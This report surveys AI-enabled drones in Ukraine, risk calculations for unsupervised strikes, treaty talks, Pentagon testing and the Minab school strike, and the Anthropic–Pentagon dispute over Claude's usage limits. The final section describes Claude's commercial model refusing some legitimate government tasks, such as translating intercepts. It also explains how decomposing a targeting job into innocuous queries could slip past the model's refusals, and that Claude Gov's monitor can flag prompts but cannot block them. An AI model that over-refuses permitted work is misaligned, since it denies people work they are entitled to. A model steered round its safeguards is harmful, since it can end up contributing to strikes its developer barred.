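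A person can abort an attack only while the link works, whether a person or software selected the target. According to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, a Shahed long-range drone that Ukraine shot down had both an AI module and a radio modem that let Russian operators steer it from up to 150 km away. Its operators could in principle have stopped an attack that the software had started. A pilot who locks a drone on to a truck and then loses the signal can't call off the attack if a school bus pulls up beside the truck.

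The risk to civilians still differs greatly between these two situations. At 100 km/h, a drone that has locked on to a target covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres in about four to 36 seconds, and a person saw the target just before. A drone that searches for an hour without a link may attack something that nobody has looked at. Directive 3000.09 reflects this difference by classifying lock-on weapons as semi-autonomous and weapons that search for a class of target as autonomous.

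### What both sides have in use

Terminal guidance was still rare when analysts began writing about it. Bondar counted about 10,000 AI-enabled drones among the nearly two million that Ukraine fielded in one year, or roughly one in 200, according to Prometheus Root's *Kateryna Bondar*. Her March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that AI handled particular functions, such as navigation and target recognition, but typically not whole missions. That month she told Nover that nobody had yet deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*).

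Ukraine's Bumblebee drones had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025, according to a manufacturer's pamphlet cited in *Ukranian Drones*. The article also describes one hitting the outside wall of a warehouse that piloted drones had missed. Nobody could tell whether the strike had harmed any Russian soldiers, but a Ukrainian soldier was satisfied because he expected the Russians to move. In another mission in 2025, three Ukrainian drones coordinated with each other on when to strike a Russian position, according to a Wall Street Journal account in Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*.

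Russia's V2U drone navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain and can also select targets, according to Ukrainian military intelligence. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes a second model, the MS001, which Ukrainian air defences intercepted in the Sumy region. Both use the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars and that companies and students buy for robotics projects. Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia but says resellers widely offer it, so export controls are a weak safeguard against such drones.

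Most of what outsiders know about Russian drones comes from Ukrainians who examined the wreckage. They could inspect the hardware directly, but they also have an interest in how the world sees it.

### Has software chosen whom to kill?

News media first reported such a case in 2021, after a UN panel of experts on Libya described fighting there in 2020. The panel wrote that retreating forces had come under attack from drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with explosives. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

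The panel reported that the Kargu-2 was in Libya and described its supposed capabilities. It did not establish that any Kargu-2 was selecting its own targets when it attacked, or that one had killed anybody in that mode. The manufacturer, STM, said the drone can't attack unless an operator gives the command. Many later articles presented the case as the first killing by an autonomous drone, which goes beyond the panel's evidence.

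*Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) recounts a 2024 test that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described to New Scientist in an account published in June 2026. He said Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut. The drones had no link and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Piloted drones that inspected the area afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

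Kokhanovskyy knows the technology, but he also makes it and wants Ukraine to loosen its rules. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) adds the caution "if true". The results weren't impressive. Ten drones hit at most three targets, though an observer can't tell how many targets were there to find. One academic inferred from this one-off test that keeping a person in the loop must have worked better.

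In the best-documented case, several Russian Molniya drones, which look like model aeroplanes, attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. One failed to get round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded. It killed three civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

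Ukrainian investigators believe that Russian operators sent the drone to that particular station and left the software to choose what to hit there, most likely the propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises the New York Times investigation, lists their evidence:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- About six of them flew together, and none transmitted a radio signal.
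- They carried Jetson Orin computers.
- One computer was unencrypted, and it contained images of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of objects the drone could recognise and attack.

The missing antenna isn't enough evidence on its own. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in Rzeczpospolita, notes that a drone without one might be following a programmed route. The code is much better evidence, if the investigators read it correctly. But the wreckage that reporters saw came from two other drones, and the Times article doesn't show the one that killed the three people. Bondar said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, if further work confirms the findings.

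The evidence for both recent cases comes from one side of the war, so neither is independently confirmed. But it is much more specific than the panel's evidence on Libya, and someone has probably used such weapons. Ukraine openly says it is testing them. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its defence minister, said that a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel depots and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea for months without harming civilians, according to La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA*.

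It is unclear whether those tests complied with Ukraine's own rules. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on autonomous final targeting of people, which would allow a strike on a fuel depot. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on all fully autonomous targeting in the final stage, which would also prohibit that strike. Officials were already discussing with defence companies how to relax the rules before Fedorov spoke about the tests.

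### The limits that replace the link

Once an operator can't intervene, a drone's behaviour depends on settings chosen earlier. Engineers can limit the class of target, the area, the time and the number of attacks, and can set what the drone does if it finds no target.

The class of target matters most, because some classes are much easier to confuse with civilian objects than others. Few civilians have anything that looks like a tank or transmits like an air-defence radar, but many drive trucks. Developers can also train a drone to target people, and its software can then work as designed, correctly identify a shepherd as a person, and attack him.

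A geographic box limits where the drone may attack, but its accuracy depends on the drone's estimate of its own position. Jamming disrupts satellite navigation as well as radio links, so the V2U compares the view below with stored photographs. If snow or shelling has changed the landscape and the drone's estimate is two kilometres too far east, the box is also two kilometres out of place. A cautious design would abandon the attack whenever the drone's position is uncertain.

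A time limit is easier to enforce, because a clock keeps working under jamming. The battery also sets a time limit, but manufacturers make batteries last as long as they can, regardless of how long the commander's information stays true.

Each of these drones destroys itself in its first attack, but armies launch them in groups, with ten near Bakhmut and about six at the petrol station. Unless the drones can communicate, all six may dive at the same truck, or five may attack something else after the first has destroyed the intended target. To limit the number of attacks, a commander therefore has to count those the whole group could make.

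If the time runs out, the drone could fly back, land and switch off its fuse, or blow itself up over an empty field. None of these is fully reliable. Some of the drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode when they crashed, which helped investigators but left live explosives in a city. The same fault could stop a drone from destroying itself.

### How the danger grows with area and time

Suppose an army sends drones to look for military trucks. The area *A* contains *d* civilian trucks per square kilometre at the start, and *r* more per square kilometre arrive every hour. If the drones see everything in the area for *t* hours, they encounter about

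*N* = *A*(*d* + *rt*)

civilian trucks. Let *f* be the share of civilian trucks that the software takes for military ones. The expected number of mistakes is then *fN*, and the chance of at least one is roughly 1 − *e*<sup>−*fN*</sup> if mistakes are independent.

The table assumes 0.5 civilian trucks per square kilometre at the start, one arrival per square kilometre per hour, and a 1% error rate. These figures are hypothetical.

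| Area | Time | Civilian trucks encountered | Chance that at least one passes for a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 km | 15 minutes | 3 | 3% |
| 2 × 2 km | 1 hour | 6 | 6% |
| 10 × 10 km | 15 minutes | 75 | 53% |
| 10 × 10 km | 1 hour | 150 | 78% |

The software is the same in every row. A commander who is unsure where the enemy is may draw a larger box, but making each side five times longer multiplies the encounters by 25. Allowing four times as much time only doubles them here, because many of the trucks were there from the start. Time would matter more on a busy road with few parked trucks.

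A single small drone can't watch 100 square kilometres at once, so the larger figures suit a group of drones better. A drone might also find a real military truck before it attacks a civilian one by mistake, but this becomes less likely over time because the military trucks may leave while civilian traffic keeps arriving. If the military trucks left before the drones arrived, any truck the drones attack will be civilian.

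The software's mistakes are also correlated. If it takes one dairy's delivery truck for a military vehicle, it will probably make the same mistake with the dairy's other trucks. Testing on thousands of random trucks could miss this, and the software could then be far more dangerous in a war zone with many of these trucks than its average error rate would imply.

Commanders could use this kind of calculation to set limits for a drone that nobody can supervise. They could set a maximum chance of a wrong match, estimate the traffic from recent video and shrink the search area until the chance is within that maximum. A narrow strip of abandoned front line might meet the limit easily, but operating in a town would require either a very distinctive target or a working link.

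### When the operator chooses civilians

All these settings protect civilians only if the operator wants to spare them. The drone in Zaporizhzhia reportedly had tight limits: a narrow class of target, a single petrol station and one flight. It hit the wall by mistake. If it had worked as intended, it would have blown up propane tanks at the station, which was in a city, and perhaps killed more people.

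Armed forces may attack a petrol station if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action. But air defence officials in Zaporizhzhia describe the petrol pumps and fuel tanks there as civilian objects, and say Russia aimed its test drones at both such objects and military recruitment centres. They don't know why. Better recognition software would only have helped the drones reach civilian targets that people should not have chosen.

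UN investigators have found that drone pilots deliberately attacked people they could see. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine reported in June 2025 that short-range drones had killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, mostly in Ukrainian-controlled areas. These drones have cameras, so their pilots were often in a good position to tell who was a civilian.

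In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in and around Kherson were war crimes and amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. Over several months, drones had hit people on foot, in cars and in ambulances. A human was fully in the loop for these killings and used the live video to find the victims.

Neither limits on area and time nor human approval can prevent deliberate attacks on civilians, because the person who sets the limits wants to carry out the attacks. Only controls on people, such as orders from above, investigations and trials, might prevent them, and these work slowly if commanders approve of the attacks. Autonomy could make these controls harder to apply. A pilot's video may later identify the victim and the unit, but a drone without a link sends nothing back, and a commander can blame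 the software for the choice of target. Investigators would then need stored code like that reportedly found in Zaporizhzhia, and an army could encrypt such code in future.

According to Kramer, some experts argue that armies should one day have to put AI in their weapons, because even an imperfect drone can observe its target before it strikes, which an artillery shell can't do. This is a good argument for replacing unguided shells fired into a town, but a much weaker one for replacing a conscientious pilot who still receives the drone's video.

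### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC's proposal, first published in 2021, would make several of these settings legal requirements. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, and would have to be kept away from civilians and within limits on time, area and scale. A person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time.

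The proposal would not restrict ordinary terminal guidance, because a pilot chooses the target. It would rule out the test near Bakhmut, where the drones attacked soldiers, and the strike in Zaporizhzhia, where neither the tanks nor the place would qualify. Ukraine's tests in Crimea are harder to judge, because a tank is military by nature but a fuel depot may be a civilian one that the army uses.

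The requirement for timely intervention would be the hardest to reconcile with the reason armies want these drones. They want drones that keep working after the enemy cuts the link, when nobody can intervene. A strict reading would let a drone search only while its link works, so an army under heavy jamming would lose most of the benefit. A looser reading would accept a small search area and a short time limit instead. That might protect civilians well enough in an empty area, but it gives up the last chance to correct a mistake.

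### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Their group of experts agreed in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. In later drafts, the group's chair called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and suggested mechanisms for self-destruction or deactivation. Like the American directive, the drafts did not specify how much control would be enough, and they set no maximum area or time.

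In November 2026 the treaty's review conference met to decide what to do with this work. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) had described the work as a possible basis for a future instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

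The delegates negotiated all night and stopped just before five in the morning on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), retelling a Guardian report, says Russian objections defeated the binding mandate. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel, as well as Russia, had resisted a binding result throughout the week. The outcome left the experts with two years "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be binding.

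Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, as Anews reported. Her optimism has some basis, since the experts now have to produce an instrument, which could still be binding. But the states that blocked a treaty this time can block one again in 2028. According to the Guardian, the convention hasn't produced a new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The protocol it added in 2003 mainly deals with clearing explosives after the fighting.

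The ICRC had already called for rules in October, in *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026), and said after the conference that states had missed an opportunity. It said rules were also urgent because AI systems had shown during 2026 that they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention so that no single country could veto it. States did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008. Russia, the United States and Israel stayed out of both treaties, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in the current war. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could still discourage their allies from buying or hosting such weapons, but it would not oblige Russia to change its drones' settings.

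## Testing and monitoring in the Pentagon, and the strike on a school at Minab

Without a treaty on autonomous weapons, each government decides how to check the ones it builds. The Pentagon relies on legal review, testing, monitoring and investigations of civilian deaths. In 2026, auditors and military investigators both found gaps in these checks. The auditors examined ten of the department's AI projects, and the investigators tried to explain why American missiles had destroyed a primary school in Iran.

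### What each check can find

The Pentagon has required legal reviews of weapons since the 1970s, although Article 36 of *Additional Protocol I*, which requires such reviews, doesn't bind the United States. A lawyer considers whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. The lawyer can settle all three questions from a rifle's design. But if a drone recognises its own targets, the third answer depends on how often the software is wrong and where commanders plan to use it, so the lawyer needs test results first. The lawyer may then approve the drone only for some uses, such as attacks on radars in open country.

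Mistakes by software that proposes targets to an officer can lead to the bombing of the wrong building. Yet the software may get no weapons review, because lawyers disagree about whether it counts as a weapon or a method of warfare.

Tests with ordinary soldiers under battlefield conditions, including dust and lack of sleep, reveal faults that engineers' tests miss. For instance, the Patriot missile system kept making friendly-fire errors in tests with soldiers after the Army had revised the system's software.

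Monitoring starts once units use the system. Staff compare its output with what later turns out to be true, which is difficult in a war because often nobody can visit the place that was hit. They can still watch for indirect signs of trouble, such as the software suddenly flagging twice as many trucks or operators rejecting more of its suggestions.

Investigators examining civilian deaths can find mistakes that nobody suspected before the attack. Their work protects other people only if the findings reach whoever maintains the software or the target list.

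### Software that keeps changing

A rifle stays the same after it passes its review, but engineers may update a drone's recognition software every few weeks because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage. Training on new pictures can alter the whole model, so a version that is better at finding hidden trucks may be worse at recognising ambulances.

Under Directive 3000.09, someone has to decide when updates have changed a weapon so much that its old approval no longer covers it. Fifty small updates can add up to a large change even if none looks important on its own.

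Engineers can run each new version on stored video overnight. This takes little effort and catches many new faults, but the video won't contain a trick that the enemy invented last week. Slow reviews are also dangerous, because if approval takes six months, soldiers spend those months using software that the enemy has learned to fool.

A system can get worse without any update. Snow may cover the landmarks it relies on, or a building on its list of targets may become a school.

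### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of its trials, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need so many clean trials that a system with exactly that failure rate would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

0.999<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

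They need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number to more than 4,700.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

No army fires 3,000 expensive missiles to test one type. Thirty firings without a failure would rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 10, so testers rely heavily on simulations and must also show that the simulations resemble the battlefield. If engineers update the software every month and restart the count each time, they need about 36,000 trials without a failure a year.

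The result holds only for conditions like those in the tests. If 150 of the 3,000 trials took place in snow, those 150 would rule out only failure rates above about 2% in snow, 20 times as high as 1 in 1,000. A video with 3,000 frames also doesn't count as 3,000 trials, since a model that misreads a truck in one frame will probably misread it in the next.

Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times. If each of 1,000 targets independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong target would be 63%.

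### Ten projects out of 378

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the Pentagon's AI safeguards, on 14 October 2026. According to the review, the Pentagon calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI", and one aim is to speed up adoption. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for this work. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the department had signalled that it should implement the tenets, but that they were not a formal instruction.

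The auditors surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon and asked each about one selected project, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) describes. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February. AiF's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a Russian newspaper article on the review, lists several of the ten:

- sensors that spot enemy drones for the Army's planned XM30 fighting vehicle;
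- target recognition for the Navy's uncrewed vessels;
- a system that lets air and sea drones from different manufacturers work together;
- AI agents that help small Marine units make decisions when they can't reach headquarters.

According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report, six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. This isn't necessarily bad, because a team that looks for risks should find some. It would be more worrying if the other four teams hadn't looked.

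Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. Requirements are the buyer's list of what a system must do. If the buyer requires a sensor to spot drones two kilometres away but sets no limit on false alarms, a sensor that mistakes half of all birds for drones could still pass.

Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so this may be understandable. But monitoring needs records and staff, which are harder to add once a system is in use.

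Ten projects, one from each of ten organisations, can't represent all 378. Even if the auditors had picked the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 65%. Most officials said they had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but they had a reason to make their own work look good, so such assurances are less convincing than their admissions.

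The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had permission to employ ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026, a finding that doesn't depend on the review's small sample. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan. A council where officials could discuss shared problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four of the ten organisations said they had difficulties during that time that more collaboration could have eased.

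GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October. Its officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

In a speech at SpaceX in January, Hegseth complained about staffing and committee cycles that last months or years, and said moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The department demands that suppliers accept any lawful use of their models, so it has to rely more on its own controls. Three people are very few to help oversee those controls across hundreds of projects.

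Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology objects to treating responsibility and speed as opposites. He told Military Times that responsible AI should be seen as the same thing as AI that works in operations. He is right about tests that find faults, since a drone that attacks the wrong truck is also wasted. But a commander could still be right that a system with a known fault is better than nothing if the fault is rare and the enemy is attacking.

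### The strike at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. The school stood on land that had once been part of the neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound.

Sources give different death tolls:

- Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said the strike killed 150 students, as Reuters reported in Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Reuters couldn't confirm this.
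- Iranian officials gave totals of between 168 and 180, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. The article quotes an Iranian-American journalist who doubted the count because it came only from the regime.
- Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Shalev also cites an independent count of 157 dead, 123 of them children.
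- Bloomberg, in its later investigation, put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

The last three figures are close enough that the exact total matters little. Bloomberg calls the strike the American targeting error that has killed the most children this century.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong, although the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Shalev reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds in September to believe that the United States had carried out this attack and another on a sports facility, and that both were war crimes (AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026)). It said American forces had failed to do everything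 feasible to verify the target, and that this went beyond negligence.

It classed the attack on the school as indiscriminate. The attackers apparently aimed at that building and hit it, so the finding doesn't depend on the missile being inaccurate. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires for a conviction.

### An entry nobody corrected

Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. They said intelligence staff had identified the site years earlier as a military compound and never corrected the entry. Commercial satellite images support the claim that the entry was out of date. By 2017, walls and entrances separated the school from the base, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch, painted walls and play markings. The school also had an official website.

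One American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting, so the warning never reached the target list.

Before the war, the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and planners had little time to finish the list. They loaded the old entry into the Maven Smart System, and the school became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

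No amount of missile testing would have prevented the strike on the school, because the missiles hit what the planners had chosen. To prevent it, someone had to compare the site's entry on the target list with a recent picture. A simple rule could have forced that comparison by keeping a fixed site off the list unless a person had checked it within, say, the past six months.

### Maven's part

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video and other images. Google worked on it until its employees protested in 2018. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff manage an operation from choosing targets to giving orders. The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office, whose mission is an "SI-First" military, supports the system, according to Soldier Systems (2026).

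Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets. The officials told Bloomberg that before the attack on Iran, Maven had cut much of this work to several minutes. They also said some staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

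These accounts don't conflict. Maven may have worked exactly as designed while its users assumed that it did a check it had never done.

| Claim about Maven | Evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| The school passed through Maven on its way to the target list | Officials involved in the inquiry | Credible, but the Pentagon hasn't published it |
| Staff relied on Maven too much | The same officials | Credible, but nobody has published how many staff or which decisions |
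| Maven wrongly identified the school as a military site | None published | Unlikely, since the wrong label was already in the intelligence data |
| Maven malfunctioned | None published, and Palantir denies it | Conjecture |
| Planners without Maven would have noticed the school | None published | Conjecture, since the entry had been wrong for years |

In Gaza, according to the officers' testimony, the danger was that staff accepted a machine's judgment about a person. At Minab, the error was apparently an old one made by a person, and some staff trusted software to catch it. Both are forms of automation bias, but the second is harder to notice because the screen doesn't show the checks the software has skipped.

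Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already caught some, according to a person familiar with the matter. This could help a lot if people keep checking too. Suppose reviewers find 70% of outdated entries and the software finds 80%. If they miss entries independently, 6% get past both. If the reviewers stop looking because the software now does it, 20% get through.

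### The staff who didn't review the school

After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian harm. The teams map the civilians and buildings around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Hegseth dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut staff across several teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

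Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine in recent years. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the teams in planning. They couldn't tell whether reviewers would have raised questions about the school. A team that used the same database without looking at new images could have missed it too.

The number of staff limits how much such a team can check. If each of 1,000 targets takes 15 minutes to check, ten people would need two and a half ten-hour days, and one person would need 25.

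Hegseth argues more broadly that bureaucracy and restrictive rules make American forces slower and less lethal. Speed matters in an opening attack, because missiles that survive the first day can kill people the next day. But the school's entry had been on file for years, so staff could have checked it long before anyone ordered an attack. Cutting the staff who could do such checks in advance therefore saves very little time when an attack comes.

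Hegseth has also cut the office that oversees operational testing, which was created in 1983 to give Congress an independent view of whether weapons work. In May 2025 he ordered its staff cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He argued in a memo that the office did redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The proposed two-thirds cut in its funding would shrink it further. The Army, Navy and Air Force still run their own tests, but with a smaller office overseeing them, they have more say over whether the weapons they want have passed.

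### An investigation without a published report

In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. The officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been all but complete for several months. However, *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites a July CNN report that the Pentagon had failed for months to launch the inquiry's final phase. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also relays CNN, describes a delayed review of the intelligence, so the accounts may concern different parts of the work.

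In October, sources said senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, called the delay "disgraceful".

A provision in the House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could avoid the deadline by leaving the investigation open. A fixed date would be harder to avoid, and other planners could learn about the outdated entry and the disconnected databases from an interim report, before officials decide whom to blame.

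### Project Agincourt

Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command will need these checks more than most headquarters because it is meant to get large numbers of drones into service quickly. Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, leads Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has developed uncrewed systems, is the team's chief operating officer.

Their memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, sets these dates:

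- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the armed forces and directions on careers in robotics;
- 31 December 2026: confer with Congress on powers to buy equipment and act somewhat like a separate service;
- 7 January 2027: propose a commander to the president;
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability.

None of these milestones concerns testing. The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly, keep adapting them and win "the cost exchange", which means spending less on weapons than the enemy spends on stopping them. The project has not said publicly how many trials a new drone will need, who will run them or what happens after an update. It may be leaving these questions to the services and to Directive 3000.09, whose testing rules still apply.

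Cheap drones could make testing easier. An army that buys 100,000 of them can afford to crash 3,000 in trials, which it could never do with Tomahawks, and it can compare versions in the field every week. But according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. If he gives the new command authority over both buying and testing, the officers who have to deliver drones by October would also decide when the drones have passed their tests.

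## Language models for defence: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The company that supplies an AI system can also limit how a military uses it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, kept terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted both limits removed. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. One court has ruled against him and another for him, under different laws.

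### Adapting a general model for government

The commercial version of Claude is poorly suited to intelligence work, because a model trained not to help with violence may refuse an analyst's request to translate an intercepted message about a planned bombing. Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence, according to the partisan site PJ Media's account of the court record, *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

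Anthropic then built Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. These models refuse less often when they handle classified material. The Pentagon has used them since March 2025 through other companies' platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

By January 2026, Anthropic also had a usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers with fewer restrictions than its commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and analysis of foreign intelligence. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), another partisan account, adds weapons development.

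A customer needs both an exception to the policy, which permits an analyst to ask a question, and a model that will answer it. In 2025, for example, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this.

### Where a limit can sit

A developer can build a limit into the model, add software that checks requests, control the servers, or write the limit into a contract. Each works differently once the model runs on a classified network. The table's details about Claude Gov come from evidence the government did not dispute in the California case.

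| Layer | How it limits use | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model declines the request | Refusals still work, but Anthropic can't add or remove any without training a new model, which the Pentagon tests before accepting |
| Filters and monitoring | Separate software checks requests and may block them | Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores |
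| Hosting | Whoever runs the servers can cut off a user | Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down the model |
| Contract | The customer promises not to use the model in certain ways | The promise still binds the customer, but Anthropic can't see the prompts and may never learn of a breach |

If an officer openly asks Claude to pick targets for a group of drones, with nobody approving the attacks, its training may lead it to refuse. But an engineer could split the job into steps that look harmless, such as asking whether two pictures show the same type of vehicle, and have another program use the answers to launch attacks. Claude couldn't refuse to take part in the attacks, because it would have no information about them.

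The contract would cover this disguised use too, but Anthropic would probably find out only if someone told it. Its two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on a model it had already delivered, so they depended almost entirely on the Pentagon keeping its word.

The limits were also narrower than they might sound. If an officer asks Claude to rank the people in a village as targets and then approves each strike himself, that isn't obviously autonomous warfare. The limits would probably not have ruled out a system like Lavender if officers still approved the names.

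### From contract to ban

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms already included both limits, and the Pentagon's security agency had still granted the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two.

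On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand a general rule in a memo on AI strategy, which requires an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. In the heading of that part of the memo, he calls for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to March. Michael later said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Such an arrangement would be of little use in combat, where a Patriot crew may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire.

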